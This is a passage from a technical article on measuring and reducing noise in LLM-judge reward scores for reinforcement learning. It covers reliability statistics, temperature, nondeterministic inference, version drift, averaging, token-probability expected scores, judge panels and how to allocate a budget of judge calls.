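These figures describe how well the judges separated responses to different questions. Averaged over the 50 runs, the scores of the two responses to the same question differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.6 points of noise in a single score, so the ICC within many of the questions must have been far lower than 0.58 or 0.77. The study deliberately made the test hard by pairing strong responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4. But responses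 from a single policy may be just as similar, especially late in training.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Raw agreement can also look high because the judge gives most responses the same few scores. Suppose a judge passes 95% of responses. If it picked them at random in each run, two runs would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

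Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, use this example to argue for Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole table, regardless of response. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that passes 95% of responses and agrees with itself 90% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05.

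The developer chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, any difference counts as 1. For numbers, developers commonly use the squared difference, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. With squared differences, $D_o$ is 0.67 and $D_e$ is 0.80 in the table of four responses, so alpha is 0.17, close to the ICC of 0.20. Alpha shares the ICC's weakness, because $D_e$ grows and alpha rises if the sample contains responses of very different quality.

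Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. One task was to label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source, and another was to pick the better of two conversations or declare a tie.

| Judge | Alpha for summaries (SummaC) | Alpha for conversations (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
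| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

No judge reached 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement, on either task. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

The judges also scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The two newer models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy, but all three had very low alphas for fluency. The researchers conclude that reliability depends heavily on the quality being judged. But if nearly all the summaries were about equally fluent, even a little noise would have produced a low alpha, so the fluency scores may not have been especially noisy.

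### Temperature

Lowering the temperature makes the judge's choice of tokens less random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured the effect on pairwise choices. At the default temperature of 1.0, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question, compared with 2.8% at temperature zero. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell less, from 13.9% to 7.9%.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a similar range in a study of essay scoring, run mostly at a temperature of 0.7. He compared that setting with temperature zero for 11 judges and attributed 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores to the temperature. One judge became deterministic at zero.

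Turning sampling off makes a judge's scores more consistent, but they can still be wrong. Suppose the judge gives one response a 7 with a probability of 55% and an 8 with 45%, and another response the reverse. Their average scores are 7.45 and 7.55. At temperature zero, if the judge writes only the score, the first response always gets a 7 and the second always gets an 8. The scores no longer vary, but the difference between the responses has grown from 0.1 to a full point, so part of the noise has become bias under the definitions used here.

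Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling also lowers agreement with human labels. Their figures for the summaries only weakly support this. Balanced accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 69.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen3. None of these differences is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

### Why temperature zero isn't deterministic

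Identical calls can get different replies even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the difference to rounding and to the way servers combine requests.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the software may split these sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing at once.

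That number changes with the load on the server, so the same request can produce slightly different token probabilities on a quiet server and a busy one. Usually this has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks higher, and then everything the judge writes afterwards can change, including the score.

A server gives the same output when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but a user's results can vary because the user doesn't control what other people send. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that the variation comes mainly from a graphics chip's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time.

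Routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fix this. Slides from UNC Charlotte summarize a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different replies with the ordinary routines and one with the new routines.

This kind of consistency makes the model slower. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the original version slowed generation by 61.5%, and the one in SGLang, an open-source inference server, by about 34% on average. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so a developer debugging a reward can reproduce a random draw at a higher temperature. Deterministic inference is only an option for a judge that the developer runs, because a customer of a commercial API can't choose how the provider batches requests.

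The main experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* measured how much commercial judges vary at temperature zero. Four judges evaluated responses from ten models, with ten runs each, and the reported model version did not change. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each response with a fixed reference response. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari counted how often two runs disagreed about which of two models had the higher score on a question.

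| Judge | Arena-Hard flips | AlpacaEval 2 flips | MT-Bench order changes | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% | 7.64 |

(The order changes are for first-turn questions. Judges graded the second turn without seeing the first, which made the scores less stable.)

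Gemini's average flip rate of 5% came from 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, on which about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. On the other 87.5%, it gave the same verdict in all ten runs. The rate of disagreement within the inconsistent comparisons was similar for all four judges, so they differed mostly in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently. If close comparisons cause most of the inconsistency, as Ayyagari suspects, the flip rate will be higher in a group of similar responses than on a benchmark.

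The MT-Bench column is closest to the running example, but it doesn't measure only noise either. Gemini's average score was 9.58, so many of its comparisons must have been between two 10s or a 10 and a 9. A pair that ties at 10 in every run counts as perfectly stable, even though the judge has not separated the responses.

Ayyagari didn't stop the provider from caching judge calls, so the true rates could be higher. If caching was more common for Haiku, it could explain some of the roughly fortyfold difference between the judges. Ayyagari considers batching, hardware differences and the routing of tokens inside some models likely causes of the variation, but couldn't test them from outside the platform.

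### New model versions

A provider can also replace the judge with a new version partway through a training run. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, in which twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs in which one model was a later version of the other, or in one case a later generation.

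| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The largest corresponds to about 1.2 points on a 1 to 10 scale, twice the noise that *The Coin Flip Judge?* found. GRPO cancels a uniform shift if the judge changes between groups, but if the judge changes while the program is scoring a group, the responses graded by the stricter version get scores that are too low relative to the others.

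The newer versions ranked the essays about as well as the older ones, with correlations with the human scores that differed by at most 0.03. But two judges can correlate equally well with human scores and still disagree about which essay is better. Noise can also change between versions, as it did between Ayyagari's two Sonnet models.

Requesting a fixed version helps, though it may not stay available. One of Sunkavalli's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable to him between the Portuguese and English parts of the study because the provider had classified it as a legacy model. He recommends rescoring a fixed set of texts at regular intervals. In his simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100. A training run could likewise rescore a few dozen stored responses at intervals and pause if their average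 score changes.

### Rewording the prompt

Some studies also change the judge's instructions between runs, so their results include the effect of wording. Including that effect in the repeat-scoring test would overestimate the noise in training, because a training run normally uses one prompt throughout. Any error that the prompt's wording causes is part of the bias.

Sensitivity to wording is still worth testing separately, because a score that depends on arbitrary wording is hard to trust. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, running each of the two judges 20 times per question with each prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those changes may have been noise, since a judge that is almost evenly split can reach a different majority in another 20 runs of the same prompt.

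Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading instructions and checked whether the judges kept the same order from most lenient to strictest. The orders before and after paraphrasing had a rank correlation of 0.89 for the Portuguese instructions but only 0.56 for the English ones.

Choi and colleagues made smaller edits to the prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They fitted a statistical model that estimates both the quality of each response and how the judge uses the scale under each version of the prompt. They measured how widely quality varied among responses with the same score, and called a judge consistent if this variation changed by less than 10% between prompts. GPT-4o passed this test for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but for coherence the variation changed by 29%. A prompt that is robust for one criterion may therefore not be robust for others.

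### Why the published figures differ so much

Depending on the study, LLM judges appear nearly deterministic or not much better than chance.

| Study | Judges | Temperature | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | 3 open models | Above zero | 3 | Alpha from 0.27 to 0.79 on two tasks |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | 2 small OpenAI models | 1.0 | 50 | ICC of 0.58 and 0.77 |
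| Ayyagari | 4 commercial models | 0 | 10 | 0.13% to 9.71% of pairwise verdicts flip |
| Sunkavalli | 12 models from 4 providers | 0.7 | 3 | 7.8% of variance comes from repeated scoring |

Temperature explains part of the difference, and the spread of the responses' true scores explains another part. Because of this spread, the same judge could look excellent in one study and useless in another. With noise of 0.6 points, the ICC is 0.92 if the true spread is 2 points, 0.74 if it is 1 point, 0.41 if it is half a point and 0.10 if it is 0.2 points.

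Sunkavalli's 7.8% is low partly for this reason. Repeated scores of the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, or 0.39 points on a 1 to 10 scale. This noise isn't negligible, but the essays came from many students, and differences between essays on the same topic had a standard deviation of about 117 points. The total variance also included disagreements between the twelve judges, which made the share from repeated scoring even smaller.

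The studies also define "flip rate" differently. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, as it is here. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the term for the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge chooses A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, the flip rate is 20% by the second definition, but 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% by Ayyagari's. The average of 13.6% in *The Coin Flip Judge?* would be between 14% and 24% by Ayyagari's definition, assuming that verdicts split between two outcomes.

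How often a judge disagrees with itself also depends on the task. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the majority in 39% of runs on coding questions, but in fewer than 5% on general-knowledge questions. These numbers therefore can't replace a test with the developer's own judge, prompt and policy.

### A consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that always answers 7 has 100% exact agreement, a flip rate of zero and no within-item variation, but it is useless for reinforcement learning because every advantage is zero. The problem shows up in the ICC, which is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. But a judge that scored responses purely by length would have a perfect ICC of 1, as long as the lengths differed.

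*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a less extreme version of this problem in two small open models. The models scored each of 300 responses to 100 questions three times, on a scale from 0 to 100, using a rubric that described score ranges. Nine people also scored the responses.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
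| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama gave the same score more often when it judged a response again, but it agreed less with the human scores. Much of its average error came from scores that were too high, which wouldn't affect GRPO if the excess were the same for every response. Its low correlation with the human scores is more serious, because a uniform excess can't cause it. On mathematics questions the correlation was only 0.026, so Llama's highly repeatable scores contained almost no information about quality.

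The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain these results. However, the responses all came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and are probably much worse than those of a current policy. Two judges are also too few to show that more consistent models tend to be less accurate.

Sunkavalli's larger panel supports the distinction. For nine of the twelve judges, a single score was repeatable enough to pass his threshold of 0.80, on a scale similar to the ICC. Yet their correlations with the human scores for the Portuguese essays were only between 0.47 and 0.56. Two trained people had scored every English essay, so he could compare the judges' errors with the differences between those people's scores. The best judge did better than the second person on one of four essay sets and worse on the other three.

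Repeatability does set an upper limit on accuracy. If the noise is independent of quality, then

$$\text{Corr}(\text{single score}, \text{quality}) = \text{Corr}(\text{judge's average}, \text{quality}) \times \sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

In the table of four responses, the ICC is 0.20 and its square root is 0.45. Even if the judge's average scores ranked the responses perfectly, the correlation between a single score and response quality could be at most about 0.45. Tiwari's judges had almost no noise, so this limit was close to 1, but their correlations were still only 0.275 and 0.340.

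To decide what to fix after the repeat-scoring test, a developer can have people grade the responses in some of the groups and compare their scores with the judge's averages within each group. If the averages agree well with the human scores but the ICC is low, the main problem is noise, and averaging several calls can help. If the ICC is high but the agreement is poor, the developer needs a different prompt or a different judge.

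## Reducing the noise in each score

When a judge's scores vary too much between calls, the simplest fix is to score each response several times and use the average as the reward. A developer can also use the judge's token probabilities, combine several judges, or show the judge the whole group of responses at once. None of these methods removes errors that every call shares.

### Averaging repeated calls

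If the errors in $k$ calls are independent, the average has a noise variance of $\sigma_e^2/k$. Four calls therefore halve the standard deviation of the noise, and halving it again takes sixteen calls in total. Averaging leaves the judge bias unchanged.

Putting the smaller variance into the definition of the ICC gives the reliability of an average of $k$ scores:

$$R_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

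This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *CoEval* (2026) applies to the average score of a panel of judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an ICC of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini, so the average of four calls would have a reliability of 2.3 / 2.725, or about 0.84.

| ICC of one score | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.575 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
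| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The 0.575 describes responses to different questions, so a developer who used it for a GRPO run would probably plan too few calls. The 0.20 from the four-response example is the relevant kind of figure because it comes from comparing responses to one prompt. Raising it to 0.80 takes 16 calls.

Averaging repeated scores from one judge achieves little if the judge already gives nearly the same score each time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs. But agreement between the study's two judges was only 0.627 by Krippendorff's alpha, and more calls to Haiku would hardly have changed that.

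Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of averaging on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge must pick the best of four responses. The judge wrote a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. A tie for first place counted as wrong.

| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
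| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Three scores gave more than two thirds of the gain from eight. Eight scores from GPT-5.4 cost 5.0 times as much as one, rather than eight times, because the API charges for the prompt only once when a single request asks for several replies. Eight scores from the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4 and were more accurate.

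Much of this gain comes from breaking ties. With GPT-5.4, the tie rate fell from 20.4% with one call to 4.5% with eight. If these figures refer to ties for first place, the share of questions on which a wrong response won outright rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. On balance, about six in ten of the resolved ties went to the right response. That is better than choosing at random between two responses, but much less impressive than a 10-point gain in accuracy sounds.

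### Temperature, means and medians

Averaging only works if the calls can return different scores. A judge that is fully deterministic at temperature zero returns the same score all eight times, so the developer pays for seven calls that add no information. The average also doesn't show when the judge gave a 7 and an 8 nearly equal probability.

In Lail and Markham's tests with GPT-5.4, averaging helped more at temperature 1.0 than at zero. A single call was about equally accurate at zero (72.5%) and at 1.0 (71.7%). Averaging eight calls raised accuracy to 77.1% at zero, where the judge's scores still varied a little, and to 81.5% at 1.0. A higher temperature is therefore the better choice for a developer who plans to average.

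The mean usually keeps more information than the median or the most common score. Suppose the judge scores each of two responses five times, giving one 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 and the other 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The median and the most common score are 7 for both responses, so either method produces a tie, but the means are 7.4 and 6.8.

The median protects against stray values. If a parser misreads one score and records 7, 7, 8, 8 and 1, the mean drops to 6.2 while the median stays at 7. But fixing the parser is better than taking the median, which discards the differences between good responses.

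A majority vote suits true/false verdicts and pairwise choices. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority needed an average of 11 pairwise calls to match the verdict from 50 calls with 95% probability, and 15 for the most variable questions. The 50-call verdict is the judge's own long-run preference, which may be wrong. For a reward, the share of positive verdicts is more useful than the majority because it distinguishes a response that passes three times out of five from one that always passes.

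### Reading the expected score

If the judge's software reveals token probabilities, the program can compute an average from a single call. It reads the probability $p(s)$ of each allowed score at the point where the judge writes the number, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the weighted mean:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_s s\,p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)}$$

Suppose the judge assigns these probabilities for two responses, with the remaining 10% on words and punctuation:

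| | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 7 | 6.66 / 0.90 = 7.4 |
| Second response | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.90 | 7 | 6.21 / 0.90 = 6.9 |

At temperature zero, both responses get a 7. At temperature 1, a single score for the first response has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and averaging 16 calls would reduce that to 0.2. If the judge writes only the score, the average of valid samples converges to the expected score as the number of samples grows.

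*G-EVAL* and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (in its direct method) both used this weighted mean in 2023, but neither paper compared it with the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two for four judges on two benchmarks of human preferences. Across 120 cases, some of them pairwise, the mean was more accurate in 92.

The results for pointwise scores from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, with no explanation and half credit for ties, were:

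| Score taken from the distribution | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to an integer | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Ties again explain most of the difference. Taking the most likely score produced ties on 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, the mean identified the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. When the other methods did not tie, they were about as accurate as the mean.

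The study didn't compare the expected score with an average of several sampled scores, and it didn't train a policy. It shows that the probabilities contain information that a single integer lacks, which is a good reason to use them when they are available.

### When token probabilities mislead

Some interfaces don't return token probabilities, and others return them only for the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) used the top 20 tokens and gave any missing rating a probability of 0.00001. This barely affects the mean if the judge puts nearly all the probability on a few scores.

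The program also has to find the score's position in the reply, because an explanation may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". In the same study, the program looked first for the label "Score:", then for a nearby keyword, and finally for the last valid digit. It found the right token in all 300 replies that the researchers checked by hand.

The same score can also be written as more than one token, such as a 7 with or without a leading space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of such variants. The total probability of all allowed scores is a useful check. If it is only 0.3, the judge would probably have written something else, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 hides that problem.

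**Reasoning before the score.** Once the judge has written an explanation, the probabilities describe the score given that explanation. Suppose half of the judge's explanations notice a factual error and lead to a 5, while the other half miss it and lead to an 8. The expected score is then 5 or 8 on any one call, although the long-run average is 6.5. Writing $z$ for the explanation, the noise splits into two parts:

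$$\text{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(S \mid z)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid z])$$

The expected score removes the first part, the random choice of a number after the explanation. Only averaging over several explanations reduces the second.

Wang and colleagues found that explanations narrowed the distribution of judge scores. With scores rescaled to 0–1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. But the mean score was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases across the scoring experiments. The difference was large for Llama-3.1-8B, which was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one.

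Asking for the score first avoids the problem, unless the model reasons before its visible reply. But a judge that needs to work through a proof or a calculation may score less accurately if it has to give the score first, so this is worth testing on the actual task.

**Multi-token scores.** On a 1 to 10 scale, many judges write 10 as two tokens, a 1 followed by a 0. Suppose a judge grading an excellent response gives 1 a probability of 0.5 as the first digit, 9 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2. After a 1, it writes a 0 in 98% of cases.

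A program that treats the first digit as the whole score gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, but the correct expected score is 9.2. In GRPO, this mistake would penalize the best responses in a group, and the penalty would grow with the probability the judge assigned to 10.

The remedy is to compute the probability of the complete number. For a score of 1, the intended rule in the depression study multiplies the probability of the token 1 by the probability that the next token isn't a digit. For a 10, the program multiplies the probability of the 1 by the probability that a 0 follows it. This may require a second pass through the model, because when the judge's reply starts with 9, the program doesn't have the probabilities for the token that would have followed a 1.

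The error is worse on a wider scale. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rate answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether they were harmless) and coherence. A program that read only the first digit would turn an 85 into an 8.

An answer in that study counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. If the program had kept only the first digit of both scores, every answer would have scored below 50 for coherence, and the measured rate of misalignment would have been zero for every model.

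A scale of single digits avoids the problem, and the expected score can still be fractional. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) uses this approach with the tokens 1 to 5. It gives the example of two proof steps that deserve 3.6 and 4.4. Rounding gives both a 4, whereas the weighted mean can give them different scores.

### Criteria, examples and escalation

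Lail and Markham also tested three alternatives to paying for more judge calls. The first added a sentence telling the judge what matters for the type of question, such as valid steps and a correct final answer in mathematics. The second showed the judge an example response with its score. The third started with a cheap judge and called a more expensive one when the cheap judge's scores varied.

| GPT-5.4 prompt | One call | Eight calls | Cost of eight calls |
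|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| With a criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| With a poor response as an example | 73.8% | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| With both, plus eight mini calls | – | 82.6% | 6.8× |

Adding the criterion cost almost nothing and still helped after averaging. It seems to have helped the judge separate good responses from bad ones. The scores were about as noisy as before, with an average standard deviation of 0.31 against 0.32. The example helped a little with one call but made almost no difference with eight.

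Adding a criterion doesn't always help. With eight calls, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%, although the model's overall accuracy rose slightly. There were only 183 mathematics questions, but a drop that large is a good reason to test a new criterion with the judge that will use it.

The highest result in the study was 85.8%, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a criterion and eight calls, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 call. Lail and Markham describe this as a gain of 13.5 points, but the 72.3% baseline came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a result for a single Haiku call, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the method rather than the model.

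Escalation was a poor use of money. Variation in the scores predicted errors only slightly better than chance, and rescoring some of the responses rarely changed the winner. A version limited to an average of two GPT-5.4 calls per response reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight mini calls were cheaper and more accurate.

Lail and Markham switched off the judges' internal reasoning. They acknowledge that reasoning may reduce variation. A reasoning judge might therefore gain less from averaging.

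### Panels of different judges

Calling one judge nine times reduces the noise in the score but not the judge's bias. Using nine different judges can also cancel some of the bias if they make different mistakes, though in practice they share many of them.

If the errors of $k$ equally good judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

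independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 51 in all, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If further judges had the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 judges.

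*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure of 3.51 for ten open-weight judges. Using judges from different model families, varying the prompt style or changing the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Both results concern categorical verdicts, so correlations between 1-to-10 scores may differ.

The Spearman–Brown formula can also overestimate the reliability of a mixed panel, because it assumes that each new judge is as reliable as the others and equally correlated with them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) therefore treats its estimate for five judges from different providers as an upper bound.

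A panel still makes sense if several judges are about equally accurate and cost about the same, since it reduces random noise as much as repeated calls do and may also remove some bias. Adding a much weaker judge can make the average less accurate. In Lail and Markham's study, a weighted blend of GPT-5.4 and its mini version scored 80.2% on held-out questions, no better than GPT-5.4 alone.

In GRPO, every judge on the panel should score all eight responses, so that differences in the judges' strictness don't look like differences in quality. A judge that uses a wider range of scores has more influence on the average. Standardizing each judge's scores within the group corrects this, but it magnifies the noise of a judge that gave all the responses nearly equal scores.

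### Scoring a whole group in one call

The judge can also see all eight responses together and score or rank them in a single reply. This takes one call instead of eight and lets the judge compare the responses directly.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on questions about images, with eight responses per question. A program checked the answers. GPT-OSS-20B then ranked the reasoning behind the correct ones in a single call, with ties allowed. If $n$ responses were correct, each one's score was

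$$s_i = \frac{\text{responses ranked below } i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{responses tied with } i}{n-1}$$

If the judge ranked one of four correct responses first, tied the next two and put one last, their scores were 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The training code then subtracted the average of these scores from each one and added the result to the reward for a correct answer.

The researchers counted an answer as reliable only if it was correct and its reasoning supported it. On average over five benchmarks, the trained policy gave reliable answers to 54.7% of questions, compared with 52.3% when the same judge scored each response separately and 47.4% with no judge. More than half of the 2.4-point advantage over separate scoring came from one benchmark, WeMath. The two rewards also used different formulas, so showing the judge the responses together may not explain the whole difference.

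*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) takes an intermediate approach for long, open-ended responses. The judge compares small sets of responses over several rounds, and those that do well move on to the next round.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Average score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | One or more per response | 38.98 |
| Every pair compared | 28 | 46.25 |
| Three-round tournament | 21 | 52.28 |

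A drawback of joint scoring is that errors within a group are no longer independent. Misreading one response may change the scores the judge gives to several others. GRPO cancels out an error that shifts all eight scores equally, but not a preference for whichever response comes first.

Wang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o directly for a ranked list identified the better response in about 86% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 83.2% when it computed an expected score for each response separately. But direct ranking was also the most sensitive to the order of the responses among the list methods they tested. Averaging several joint calls reduces this error only if the program shuffles the responses each time. A single failed reply also leaves the whole group without scores.

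Rankings also keep the average reward constant however much the policy improves, because the average share of comparisons won within any group is always one half. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still pushes the policy toward the winners. The developer needs a separate test to measure progress, since the reward curve can't show it.

### Spending a fixed number of judge calls

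With 32 judge calls per prompt, a developer could score 32 responses once each or eight responses four times each. Repeated scoring makes each reward more reliable, but scoring more responses gives the policy more examples to learn from, and the noise in their scores partly averages out in the update.

A simple model compares the two. If the size of a response's score is unrelated to how strongly that response would change the weights, and $N$ responses have $k$ scores each, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to

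$$V = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}{N}$$

The true spread $\tau$ appears because the policy's responses are themselves a random sample, and perfect scores wouldn't change that. If judge calls are the only cost and the budget is $B$ calls, then $N = B/k$ and

$$V = \frac{k\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2}{B}$$

This is smallest at $k = 1$, so the developer should score each response once and sample more responses. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for dividing a fixed number of responses among prompts, and likewise concludes that sampling one response for each of many prompts is better than sampling several for each of a few.

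Responses aren't free, however, because the policy has to generate them and train on them. If each one costs as much as $c$ judge calls, the best number of scores per response is about

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma_e}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

rounded to a whole number and never less than one. In the four-response example, the noise was 0.58 points and the true spread 0.29, a ratio of 2. The table shows the variance of the update for the same total spending, relative to one score per response:

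| Scores per response | Reliability of each reward | Responses free | Response costs 1 call | Response costs 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 2.40 | 1.35 | 0.72 |

Scoring each response more than once is worthwhile when responses are similar in quality and take much more compute to generate than to judge, for example when a small judge grades long reports. If the true spread were 1 point and the noise 0.6, two scores per response would be worthwhile only once generating a response took as much compute as several judge calls. The model leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so it is better for choosing between one score and four than between three and four.

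The developer can put the extra responses into larger groups or spread them over more prompts. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested group sizes from 4 to 128 with the total number of responses fixed and found that 64 was usually best. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that small groups were better when computing power was limited and large groups were better when it was plentiful. Both papers used mathematics problems, so neither shows how a noisy judge would change the best group size.

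If memory limits the group to eight responses, extra judge calls can only be used to score the same responses again, but the program doesn't have to divide the calls equally. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give the next call to the response whose average score is least certain. This is the response with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its scores and $n_i$ is the number of calls it has received.

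Suppose two of the eight responses have a noise variance of 1 and the other six have a noise variance of 0.1. With 26 calls, the rule gives ten to each of the first two and one to each of the others, so every average has a variance of 0.1. With three calls per response, the averages for the two noisier responses would have a variance of 0.33.

In practice, the program has to estimate these variances. Saha and colleagues first score every response a few times, then use a cautious upper estimate of each variance. This matters for integer scores because the program would otherwise estimate zero noise after two 7s in a row. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, their method needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error.

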